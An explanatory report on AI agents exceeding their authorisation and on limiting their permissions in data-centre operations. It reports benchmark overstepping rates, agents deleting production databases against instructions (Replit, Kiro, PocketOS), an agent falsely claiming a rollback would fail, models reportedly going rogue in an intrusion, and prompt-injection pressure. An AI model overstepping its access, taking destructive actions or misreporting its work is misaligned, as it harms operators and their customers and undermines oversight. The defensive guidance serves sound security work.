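Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. They used two levels of reasoning effort and three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded what the user had authorised in 19.2% of runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3.

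Checking whether the agent finished the job would have missed most of this overstepping. Agents overstepped in 1,209 of the 6,327 runs they completed, or 19.1%. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with overstepping rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

In one run, the user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. The agent listed the computer's running processes and environment variables (settings that often include passwords), searched the home directory outside its workspace and read a private finance file there. It then ran out of steps before finishing the task. File permissions limited to the workspace would have blocked the finance file and still given the agent everything it needed.

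In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than under pressure from a malicious instruction planted in the material (17.6%). An operator who defends only against prompt injection would therefore miss many of these failures. However, the comparison depends on which attacks the researchers chose, and a more skilful attacker might succeed more often.

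Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, agent program, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may not have caused the restraint, because an agent cautious enough to ask in a given run might have behaved well anyway. The simulated user was also always available and never approved an overstep, which can't be expected of a busy administrator.

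Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. The tasks are based on known failures, and each contains some pressure to overstep, so the rate for everyday work could be much lower. Other features of the test lower the estimate. It counts only the violations listed in advance for each task, and it limits each run to five minutes, whereas an operations agent might work for hours and have many more chances to overstep. The ten fields covered do not include data-centre operations, though software development comes close.

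### When extra access would improve the answer

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. Each of its 648 scenarios offers the agent a useful but forbidden shortcut and a slower way to do the job properly. In one, an agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs, but it could improve the email by looking through private customer records and a manager's mailbox.

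The models that completed at least 90% of tasks took a forbidden step in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest rate in ToolPrivBench, did so in 57%. A likely reason for the difference is that a narrow tool worked as well as a powerful one in ToolPrivBench, whereas in these tasks the extra access improves the result. Most violations involved reading too much data, and far fewer involved a forbidden tool. A model can therefore avoid administrator tools and still read a mailbox unrelated to its task.

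Cao and colleagues say their stress test does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. They kept only scenarios in which agents took a forbidden step in at least two of eight trial runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models used in those trials, later had the highest violation rate of any model tested, 60.5%. Human reviewers judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of a sample of 20 scenarios. However, at least one model finished without a violation in 86% of the tasks analysed, so a permitted route usually existed.

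An agent that does very little has few opportunities to overstep, so a low rate of forbidden steps isn't always a sign of restraint. Llama 4 Maverick took a forbidden step in only 2.9% of runs, but it completed only 27% of its tasks. Zhang and colleagues found no link between completing tasks and overstepping, perhaps because all four of their models were capable.

Yubin Qu of Griffith University and colleagues also tested agents working from the command line, where much data-centre work happens. In their opening example, retold in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a user asks Anthropic's Claude Code for a clean-up and the agent deletes every file it can see, including the only copy of a production credentials file. Permission to delete only temporary files would have allowed the clean-up and protected that copy.

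### Replit and Kiro

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company that also hosts what its users build. According to Lemkin's public posts, the agent deleted the application's production database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent could have written and tested code without permission to delete live data. If it had only had access to a development copy, the same mistake would have deleted only test records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would keep development and production databases separate.

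The freeze was only an instruction, and no permission check enforced it. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. He tried one and got the data back.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an incident in December 2025 that became public the following February. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters, engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. A senior employee told the Financial Times, as quoted in The Stack, that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and that the outages were small but "entirely foreseeable".

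Amazon published a reply disputing the report. It said the disruption was "extremely limited" and affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". In a part of the statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon gave the cause as "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

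Amazon's explanation describes excess privilege. The role included permission to delete a production environment, and without that permission AWS would have refused Kiro's command. The explanation is also compatible with the newspaper's version, because the role made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have done the same damage with that role. But the unneeded permission does no harm while it belongs to an engineer who never thinks of deleting the environment. It becomes more dangerous when the engineer gives it to an agent that would delete the environment to fix a problem.

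A human check also failed. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it makes changes, but it had the overly broad permissions of the engineer running it. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems. A reviewer might catch a deletion, but a narrower role would block it even if the reviewer missed it.

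### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The deletion was a single request that took nine seconds. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, the company's test environment. It found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do this, it looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

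The company had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete volumes, including the one with the live data. Crane says he did not know this, and that Railway gave no warning when he created the token.

Railway's account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the request but differs on the tokens. Crane complained that Railway had no way to limit a token and that "every token is effectively root". Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, down to a single environment, and says the token in this case had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

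Whether a narrower token would have prevented the deletion depends on what it restricted. The project and workspace tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, but he mentions no limit on what it can do there. A token restricted to the staging environment would probably have kept the agent away from the live volume. But PocketOS wanted to manage domains, presumably for its live service, and a token restricted to the live environment might still have allowed the agent to delete the live database. The job required only permission to change domains. Crane is therefore partly right even if Railway did offer narrower tokens, because he was asking for limits on what a token can do as well as where it works.

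The incident also shows why an operator can't judge an agent's access from the credentials it was meant to use. This token was in a file the agent could read, so it was part of the agent's authority in the wider sense that Parkinson and colleagues use, even though nobody gave it to the agent for its task. Moving the token to a place the agent couldn't read would have stopped this deletion without any change to Railway's permissions.

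Several other safeguards failed. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a request sent directly by a program took effect at once. The request also deleted the volume's backups, because no separate credential protected them. Crane had to restore a three-month-old copy, and customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

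Railway keeps another set of backups at a different site in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab reports that the company eventually recovered all the data. Railway now also applies the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs, and it delays the deletion of backups. These changes would make a repeat much less harmful even if the agent had a token with the same excessive permissions.

Written rules did not prevent the deletion. Crane says that both Cursor's standard instructions and his company's own told the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked. The agent that deleted a Meta researcher's email in February 2026 had also been instructed to wait. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain its actions, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of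 why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is the true one.

Later retellings have introduced errors. Smith (2026) says in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found and used an AWS key. Crane and Abdelwahab both print the request, which went to Railway with a Railway token, so their version is much more reliable.

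Credentials can widen a break-in as well as an accident. In July 2026, cloud and cluster credentials helped an intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, spread to several internal clusters, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026).

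### How often it happens

The incidents show that an agent with excess permissions can delete a production system, but not how often this happens, because people don't hear about agents that hold the same permissions without using them. Companies also have reasons not to disclose incidents. The Kiro incident became public only about two months later, when people familiar with it talked to a newspaper, but Crane published his account the day after the deletion, partly to put pressure on Railway.

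Surveys avoid some of this selection. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm EMA. The 65% is a share of companies, not tasks, so a company where one agent overstepped once in a year counts the same as one where it happens every day. Large companies that run many agents are likely to see at least one case even if each agent is very reliable.

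In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) of the security company Cyera tried to count the incidents, using 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 drawn from incident databases, the security press and online forums. They sorted the records with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Deletion was the most common type of damage, with 65 cases, most of them involving coding agents that ran without a confirmation step.

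The count of 188 harmful cases doesn't come with a total number of tasks, so it can't be turned into a rate. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if agents had carried out a million comparable tasks in that period, and about one in 5.3 million if they had carried out a billion. An operator would want to know which is closer before deciding how much effort to put into narrower permissions.

The published numbers are also inconsistent, since the categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, and their sum of 218 matches neither total. They cover much more than excess permissions, including stalled robotaxis, runaway bills and a customer database that a company had left open to the public. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway had by then announced a full recovery, and they repeat the claim of two AWS outages without mentioning Amazon's denial. Some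 of the other cases are complaints that users posted on GitHub, which perhaps nobody else has investigated.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, followed by a steep rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents in companies. That is plausible, but more agents would produce more incidents even if each one became safer, and publicity about early cases may have led more people to report their own. Halamish and Tokarev believe that most cases never become public, especially those in which an agent exceeded its permissions without visible damage. Cyera sells products that address these risks, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The argument about unreported cases is still sound, because a company that finds an unexpected permission change can reverse it and tell no one.

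## Limiting an operations agent's access, system by system

The Kiro and PocketOS deletions each depended on a permission the job did not require. Removing such permissions takes work in every layer of a data centre, because each layer checks access separately.

Suppose a company runs 200 servers with GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. It owns some and rents the others from a cloud provider as virtual machines, and all of them belong to one Kubernetes cluster. A GPU in a server named gpu-17 starts producing memory errors. An operations agent has to find the fault, move the server's jobs elsewhere and restart gpu-17.

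The agent needs direct permissions for this in only one layer, the cluster manager. For the restart, it relies on a broker, a small trusted program that holds a powerful permission and performs only a few checked operations for others. The table shows one way to arrange this.

| Layer | What the agent may do | What it may not do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Read health data and error logs that another program collects | Log in to a server or run commands as root | The servers have no account for the agent |
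| Cluster manager | List servers, read and evict pods in the "training" namespace, and ask the broker to close a server to new work | Read secrets, create pods, edit roles or evict pods elsewhere | Kubernetes' permission check |
| Cloud account | Ask the broker to restart a rented server | Delete servers, rent new ones or change roles | The agent has no cloud credential, and a permission boundary limits the broker's |
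| Hardware management controller | Ask the broker to restart a server the company owns | Log in to the controller | Only the broker has the controller's password |
| Storage and backups | Nothing | Delete volumes or backups | The storage system accepts only other accounts |
| Network | Connect to the cluster's tools and to the broker | Connect to management controllers, backup systems or the internet | A firewall and the agent's sandbox |
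| Power and cooling | Nothing | Change any setting | The agent has no account and no network route |

The first row separates reading a server's state from changing it. NVIDIA makes the same division in software for its DGX Spark computers. Programs called collectors only read data, run without special rights and can run often. Programs called controllers make changes, so they need approval and a narrow grant of sudo, the Linux program that runs a command as root.

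### A Kubernetes role, line by line

This role covers most of what the agent does in the cluster:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: training
  name: gpu-repair
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/eviction"]
  verbs: ["create"]
```

The first line gives the format version, and the second makes this a role for a single namespace. The "metadata" lines give the namespace, "training", and the role's name, "gpu-repair". The entries under "rules" are the permissions.

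Each rule has three lines. Kubernetes sorts resource types into groups, and the empty quotation marks after "apiGroups" stand for the core group, which includes pods. The "resources" line lists the types the rule covers, and the "verbs" line lists the operations it allows. The first rule lets the agent read the descriptions and logs of pods, singly or as a list. The second lets it create an eviction, which is a request to shut a pod down in an orderly way.

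Kubernetes denies any request that the role doesn't allow. The role has no effect until the operator attaches it to the agent's service account with a separate object called a RoleBinding.

The agent doesn't need permission to create pods in order to move jobs to other servers, because most pods belong to a larger object that starts a replacement whenever one shuts down. If the other servers are full, the replacement has to wait. A training job can then continue from its last saved progress, or start again if it hasn't saved any.

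The role also leaves out permission to delete pods. Deleting them would move the jobs too, but it ignores disruption budgets, which limit how many copies of an application may be down at once. Evictions respect these budgets, but the application's owner has to set them. *Kubernetes node drain and cordon* warns that emptying a server without a budget in place can shut down every copy at the same time.

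### One namespace or the whole cluster

Servers don't belong to any namespace, so the agent needs a second role, called a ClusterRole, to list them. A ClusterRole's permissions apply throughout the cluster if the operator attaches it with a ClusterRoleBinding, but in only one namespace if the operator uses an ordinary RoleBinding. Kubernetes recommends using a RoleBinding where possible.

The difference matters most for evictions. If the company has 40 namespaces and the operator applies the eviction rule to the whole cluster, the agent can shut down pods in all 40, including the pods that keep the cluster running. Cluster-wide grants are easy to copy. A code repository hosted by Shivering Isles contains a ClusterRole that lets an upgrade program list pods, evict them and close servers to new work. According to a comment in the file, the role came from an answer on the programming Q&A site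 Stack Overflow.

Gpu-17 must be cordoned, or closed to new work, before the agent evicts any pods, or Kubernetes may place the replacements back on it. Cordoning requires permission to modify the server's entry in the cluster, and that permission also allows changes to the server's labels, which influence where pods run. In this example the agent therefore gets a ClusterRole that can only read servers, and the broker does the cordoning.

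The agent still has more access than it needs, because a Kubernetes role can't limit it to the pods on one server. If the training namespace has 300 pods and only 2 of them are on gpu-17, the agent can evict 298 that have nothing to do with the repair. A stricter operator would also move evictions to the broker, which could check each pod's location first, but would then have more code to write and maintain.

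### Permissions that look narrow

Several Kubernetes permissions give their holder far more authority than their names suggest. Earlier examples included creating pods and using the "escalate" and "bind" rights over roles. An operator should withhold all the permissions in this table from the repair agent:

| Permission | What it also allows |
|---|---|
| List secrets | Reading every secret on the list, because the reply includes the contents |
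| Create pods or jobs | Opening the namespace's secrets and storage volumes, and acting as any of its service accounts |
| Create tokens for service accounts | Acting as those accounts |
| Edit roles, with "escalate" or "bind" | Gaining permissions that the holder did not have |
| "Get" on a server's proxy | Running commands in every pod on that server |
| Modify a namespace | Changing labels that determine which security rules apply there |
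| Any operation on any resource | Using types of resource that someone adds to the cluster later |

The proxy permission is the easiest to grant by mistake to an agent that diagnoses faults. It gives access to the kubelet, the program that manages pods on each server. A "get" request normally only reads data, but a connection that starts as one can also carry commands, and Kubernetes states that the proxy permission "is not a read-only permission". Commands sent this way bypass the cluster's audit log, so an investigator might never learn what the agent had done.

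Kubernetes permissions can only add access, not deny it, so an operator can't grant an agent everything and then exclude secrets. A later grant can therefore bypass the limits of a carefully written role. If someone attaches the agent's account to the "edit" role for one urgent job, the agent has access to secrets until someone removes that role from the account.

Some software adds a deny list of its own. Red Hat, which sells a version of Kubernetes called OpenShift, offers an MCP server that connects agents to a cluster. The server is read-only by default, and administrators can block it from secrets even if its account could read them. This is a useful second check, but it covers only requests that pass through the MCP server. An agent that obtained the server's credential could bypass the check by sending requests directly to the cluster.

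### Permission boundaries in the cloud account

Cloud providers do offer a way to put a ceiling on later grants. In AWS it is called a permissions boundary, and it lists the most that a role can ever do. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, the role can perform only actions that both its ordinary policies and its boundary allow. If P is the set of actions in its policies and B the set in its boundary, then

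effective permissions = P ∩ B

Suppose the policy and boundary on the broker's role both contain only two actions, reading a server's state and restarting it. If the broker stops working and an engineer attaches a policy that allows every operation on virtual machines, the broker still can't delete any, because the boundary doesn't include deletion. The boundary grants no permissions by itself, as AWS explains, so adding an action to it has no effect unless a policy also allows that action.

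This protection disappears if the broker or the agent can edit the boundary. For a company with many accounts, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* also suggests organisation-wide limits that block actions no agent should ever take. An administrator of a single account can't lift these limits.

AWS also suggests writing policies from records of the permissions an agent has used. This is a good way to find permissions it doesn't need, but an operations agent does some of its most important work rarely. If the company's last disk failure was six months ago and the records cover three months, a policy based on them would leave out the permissions for replacing a disk, so someone who knows the job has to check the policy.

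### An identity for each agent, and credentials that expire

The repair agent in the example has its own service account, which no person or other agent uses. Microsoft warns that if several agents share one credential, nobody can tell which of them acted, and revoking one agent's access becomes slow and incomplete. Microsoft also advises using separate roles for gathering evidence and for making repairs. The company running the repair agent could also run the diagnosis under an account that has no permission to evict anything.

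A credential should also stop working soon after the agent finishes. AWS recommends issuing agents temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. If a thief copies a 60-minute token at a random moment, the token has half an hour left on average, whereas a permanent key works until someone notices the theft and cancels it. The token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file would have been harmless if it had expired.

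Short token lifetimes do little to limit the damage an agent itself can do. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and an agent that follows a malicious instruction keeps receiving fresh tokens for as long as it runs. Operators therefore also need to keep permissions narrow. They can grant extra permissions only while a particular task needs them, but then they need a way to decide what the task requires.

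Programs need a way to get these temporary credentials without storing a permanent one. NVIDIA's *Janitor Provider Configuration* describes one for Lambda, a company that rents out GPU servers. Kubernetes gives the program a short-lived token that proves which service account it runs as. The program sends the token to Lambda, receives a temporary key, and replaces that key before it expires. An administrator has to configure Lambda beforehand to accept tokens from that service account.

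Permanent keys are still more practical on some systems. For Nebius, another cloud provider, NVIDIA recommends a permanent key in production, because someone has to renew temporary keys by hand and repairs stop when one expires. An operator who uses a permanent key should at least keep it where only the broker can read it.

### Network limits and logs

A stolen credential is less useful if it works only from certain places. AWS lets operators require that an agent's requests come from an approved private network, or that the servers they target are in an approved region or have a tag marking them as open to agents. These conditions restrict when the agent's permissions apply without changing the permissions themselves. The agent must not be able to edit the tags, or it could mark any server as open to itself.

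The agent's network connections need limits too. In the example, it can reach the cluster's tools and the broker but not the management controllers. If it found an administrator's password for gpu-17's controller in an old log, it couldn't use the password because it has no route to the controller. Blocking internet access also makes it much harder for an attacker to use a malicious log line to get the agent to send data out.

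When something goes wrong, an investigator has to be able to tell the agent's actions from those of the person who gave it the task. Microsoft recommends recording the agent's identity, the role it used, the resource, the action, the time and the user on whose behalf it acted, plus a code that links related steps in different systems. If an engineer named Priya had asked for the repair, the record of an eviction would show that the agent carried it out at her request. A log of what the model wrote can't replace these records because it doesn't show what the tools did.

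Red Hat's MCP server attaches a marker to its requests so that the cluster's audit log shows which ones came from an AI agent. The marker is only text, so another program could leave it out or imitate it. A separate service account is better evidence, because Kubernetes checks the credential before it records the account's name.

### When the repair itself needs root

An engineer might object that these limits would prevent the agent from making real repairs. Restarting a server or resetting a GPU takes root or equivalent access, so an agent without it could only describe the fault and wait for someone else to fix it.

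These repairs require root, but the broker can have it instead of the agent. Programmers have long divided programs into a large part without special rights and a small part that has them. This technique is called privilege separation, and the remote-login program OpenSSH uses it. The agent can be the large part, because it doesn't need root itself. It reads logs that may contain text from strangers, and its next action is hard to predict. The broker can be a few hundred lines of ordinary code that never reads a log.

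In the example, the broker offers two operations, "cordon this server" and "restart this server". Each takes only a server's name as input. Before acting, the broker checks that the request came from the repair agent's account and that the name is on the list of GPU servers. For a restart, it also checks that no jobs are running on the server. It then carries out the operation with its own credential and reports the result. The agent never sees the credential, so it can't leak it or use it for anything else.

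NVIDIA publishes software that works in much the same way. NVIDIA's *NVSentinel* is an open-source set of programs that find and repair faults in GPU servers, and the company uses it in its own DGX Cloud clusters, according to NVIDIA's *Automate Kubernetes AI Cluster Health with NVSentinel*. It follows fixed rules and has no language model, but an agent could hand over a repair at the same point. A restart goes through these steps:

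1. One program waits until the faulty server has no jobs left and checks that nobody has already requested a repair. It then creates an object called RebootNode, in which the only instruction is the server's name (NVIDIA's *Fault Remediation* gives the template).
2. A second program, the Janitor, picks up the object. The operator can give it a list of servers to refuse, such as those that run the cluster itself.
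3. The Janitor contacts a third program, the Janitor Provider, over an encrypted connection and presents a token for its service account.
4. The Janitor Provider checks the token and uses its cloud credential to restart the server.
5. The Janitor waits until the server is ready for work again and marks the request as complete.

Only the Janitor Provider has the cloud credential, and it runs in a separate pod so that a fault in the Janitor doesn't expose the credential. According to NVIDIA's *Janitor*, operators can also choose a manual mode, in which a person approves and carries out the restart.

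An operator connecting an agent to NVSentinel would have to choose carefully where to connect it. A Kubernetes role can let the agent create RebootNode objects but can't control which server it names in them. An agent that created them directly would also skip the first step, including the wait for jobs to finish. A small program in front of the Janitor could repeat those checks on the agent's requests.

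The broker can still be a confused deputy if a malicious line in a log causes the agent to name the wrong server. But the attacker gains very little if the broker restarts only empty servers on its list and limits how many servers it cordons.

A broker doesn't help with a fault that nobody has seen before, when an engineer would log in as root and try things. An operator could let the agent do this on gpu-17 alone, after moving its jobs away, removing it from the cluster and deleting the credentials stored on it. The operator would reinstall the server before using it again. Root access to an empty, disconnected machine puts little else at risk. Skipping the preparation makes the risk much greater because, according to the Kubernetes documentation, someone who controls a server can often use it to gain further access to the cluster.

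### Emergency accounts

Brokers and the systems that check identities sometimes fail. If the whole cluster goes down, a broker running inside it can't restart anything. Operators therefore keep an emergency account with root-level access, called a break-glass account after the glass panel over a fire alarm.

The emergency account has to work when other systems have failed, so its credential can't depend on the company's usual login system. Operators commonly keep the credential in a safe or a separate password store that takes two people to open. Any use of it alerts people who were not involved. Once the emergency is over, the operator changes the credential and reviews what people did with it. Staff also need to practise using the account, so that they find out before an emergency if the password no longer works.

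Emergency accounts make tight limits easier to accept, because operators don't have to give an agent broad permissions all the time in case of a rare emergency. These accounts are for people, because an agent that could retrieve the credentials whenever it judged a fault serious enough would always have root-level access.

A credential for the Kubernetes group "system:masters" is dangerous because the group's members skip every permission check, and removing their roles does not limit their access. The Kubernetes project advises against adding users to the group. A company that keeps such a credential for emergencies must make sure that no copy remains in a script, a backup or a file that the agent can read.

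### Authority that remains

A broker moves root-level access to a safer place but does not remove it. On servers that a company owns, NVIDIA's software restarts a machine by running a privileged container on it with access to the machine's own file system. The Janitor Provider, which starts these containers, could therefore run any command as root on any server in the cluster. The operator has to protect it more carefully than the agent and restrict who can change its code.

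That method also works only if the server still responds. If gpu-17 has hung completely, only its management controller can restart it. A broker that sends restarts through these controllers would have an account on every one, ideally with a role such as Lenovo's that covers power and little else. If a manufacturer offers no role narrower than Operator, the broker's account will be able to do more than restart servers.

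Cloud providers vary in the same way. AWS has separate permissions for restarting and deleting a virtual machine. NVIDIA tells operators on AWS to grant both, since NVSentinel can also replace a server, but it tells operators on Lambda, another cloud provider, to leave out the deletion role if they only restart servers. Akamai uses broader tokens, and the token that allows a restart also allows deletion. Customers can further restrict the identity behind the token, though NVIDIA had not tested those settings when it described them.

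An agent can do harm even if its permissions only let it restart a server. On Oracle's cloud, NVSentinel's restart cuts the power without waiting for the operating system to shut down, which can corrupt data if jobs are still running. A training job loses its unsaved work if the server restarts at the wrong moment, and an agent that restarts a healthy server every ten minutes makes it effectively unusable. No permission system can prevent this while still allowing the agent to do its job, so the operator has to limit how often and how widely the agent can act.

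### Limiting how many machines one mistake can reach

A principal's blast radius is the most damage it can do if it is mistaken or compromised. An agent allowed to restart any of the company's 200 servers could take all of them down without exceeding its permissions. NVSentinel guards against this with a circuit breaker, which stops new repairs when the software has cordoned too many servers in a short time.

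By default, the breaker trips when NVSentinel has cordoned half the GPU servers within five minutes. Operators can set an absolute limit as well. NVIDIA's *Circuit Breaker* gives the threshold as

T = min(⌈N × p / 100⌉, M)

where N is the number of GPU servers, p the percentage and M the absolute limit, if there is one. The brackets mean rounding up. With 200 servers and the default settings, T is 100. If the operator sets M to 5, the breaker trips at the fifth server.

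The default limit is high for a company that can't spare half its servers. It also counts only recent actions, so a steady series of mistakes can stay below it. A faulty program that cordoned 19 servers a minute would cordon 95 in any five minutes, just under the limit, and all 200 in about eleven minutes. With M at 5, a program that cordoned 4 servers every five minutes could still cordon the whole cluster, but it would take a little over four hours, which at least gives people time to notice.

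AMD's *Auto Remediation of GPU nodes* describes a different limit, on how many repairs can run at once. Any others wait in a queue until one finishes. This suits restarts better, because with a limit of 3, no more than 3 servers should be down for repair at a time, however many requests the agent makes. But the default is zero, which AMD's software treats as no limit, so operators have no protection unless they change the setting.

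NVIDIA's breaker stays tripped until a person investigates and resets it, so servers that recover in the meantime stay out of service. The software stores the breaker's state in an ordinary Kubernetes configuration object, and anyone who can edit that object and restart the software can reset the breaker. An agent with those two permissions could therefore reset the breaker meant to limit it.

The limit also has to be somewhere the agent can't bypass it. NVSentinel's breaker stops NVSentinel from cordoning servers, but it doesn't stop an agent that has its own permission to cordon them. This is another reason to give the cordoning permission to the broker, which can then count requests of every kind.

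### Backups and delayed deletion

Caps on the number of machines don't help when one command destroys something irreplaceable. The repair agent has no permission to delete storage volumes, but the company should plan for when some agent does. At PocketOS, the same token was enough to delete both the data and the backups.

It is safer to keep backups in a separate account with credentials that production systems never hold. The backup system logs in to the production storage with a read-only role and copies the data out. Since production can't log in to the backup system, someone who takes over the whole cluster still can't reach the copies. The backup system's credential needs protection against theft because it can read production data, though it can't delete any.

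The backup account also needs protection from its own administrators' mistakes. Many storage systems offer a retention lock, which prevents anyone from deleting a copy until a set date. The company then pays to keep some data it no longer wants, and it may have to plan around laws that require it to erase personal data on request.

Delayed deletion protects the original data. The system hides a deleted volume at once but keeps its contents for a fixed period, during which an administrator can restore it. Railway, for example, keeps them for 48 hours. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, 48 hours is too short. An account that can delete volumes should not also be able to erase their contents before the period ends.

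Delayed deletion and backups don't protect against everything. An agent that fills a database with wrong values hasn't deleted anything, so the delay never starts, and the errors may spread into newer backups before anyone notices, leaving only the older copies correct. Backups also can't undo a leak of private data.

### How NVIDIA runs its own operations agents

In November, NVIDIA (2026) described how it uses agents on its own large GPU clusters. Engineers there used to compare several dashboards to find out why a training job had slowed down. They can now ask a central agent in a chat window, and it passes the work to specialised agents for hardware, job recovery, Kubernetes, cluster management and other areas. These agents detect failures, look for a common cause across the layers and recommend what to do.

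The agents reach other systems through MCP servers, each with a small set of approved tools. The hardware agent can have different tools from the Kubernetes agent, and engineers can add an agent without giving the existing ones new tools. Engineers can also trace every action. According to an AI-generated summary that NVIDIA published with the article, one lesson from production was to keep investigations read-only so that engineers would come to trust the agents, and to show engineers the evidence before they acted on it.

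The agents can do more than read, since NVIDIA's diagram of the system includes running commands to resolve a problem. The summary also lists web search and code execution among the agents' shared tools. Web pages are untrusted text, and a search query can carry private information out, so an agent that reads internal logs and searches the web has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta even if it can't change any servers. Narrow tools for each area don't remove that risk, which depends on what the sandbox allows the agent to send.

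The sandbox is NVIDIA's OpenShell, which restricts the agent through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent can't switch off these restrictions by editing its own files or ignoring its prompt. NVIDIA has since given OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Kubernetes. According to *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026), the companies that build OpenShell into their products will now govern it jointly.

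Several customers or teams, called tenants, may share one of these clusters. The summary describes separate agents, tools, sandboxes and Kubernetes permissions for each tenant, so that one tenant's agent can't read another's data or interfere with its jobs. NVIDIA's central operations staff keep a broader view, because a fault in a shared network switch may affect several tenants at once. An agent working for those staff needs some of that view too, so its credentials are the most valuable for an attacker to steal.

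## Setting permissions for each task

The repair agent for gpu-17 has the same role whether it is reading an error log or moving jobs off a server. It does not need permission to evict pods during a diagnosis, but if an operator removes that permission, the agent cannot do the repair. Researchers have therefore built systems that set an agent's permissions for each task, and sometimes for each step.

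A fixed list of permissions can't suit every task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its study of skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add an ability to an agent. One skill inspects a code repository, collects details about the computer and sends a report to an outside address. All of that is legitimate if the user asked for a report on the repository and the computer to be sent to that address. If the user asked only for a local summary of risky changes, collecting and sending the details goes beyond the task.

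Wu and colleagues found actions that went beyond the task in 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, or about 10%. They then rewrote skills so that such actions ran only when the task called for them. In their test, this cut excessive actions by 89%, and every legitimate task still worked.

### Where to enforce the decision

A language model can help choose the permissions for a task, but other software has to enforce them, because text that the agent reads can change what the model does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for checking permissions at the tool call, when a plan becomes an action. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds that a tool call has a name and a fixed set of arguments, so ordinary code can compare it with a rule much more easily than it could a model's reasoning.

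An operator can narrow a grant at several levels:

| What the operator limits | Example for the repair agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | During a diagnosis, it has only tools that read | A tool that reads logs may open every server's log |
| Calls | It may request one restart, after the server's jobs have moved | It may name the wrong server |
| Arguments | The restart request must name gpu-17 | It may restart gpu-17 when no restart is needed |
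| Returned data | The log tool returns fault codes and leaves out free text | A wrong code may still mislead it |
| Delegation | A helper agent may read logs but not evict pods | The helper's report may contain a malicious instruction |

Hiding a tool from an agent limits the agent only if the surrounding software also refuses calls to that tool, because a model can produce the name of a tool that is not on its list. Controlling the tool list is not enough by itself. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common frameworks for building agents. These frameworks controlled which tools an agent received but did not check by default whether each call was authorised. An agent with a restart tool could then restart any server that the tool's credential could access.

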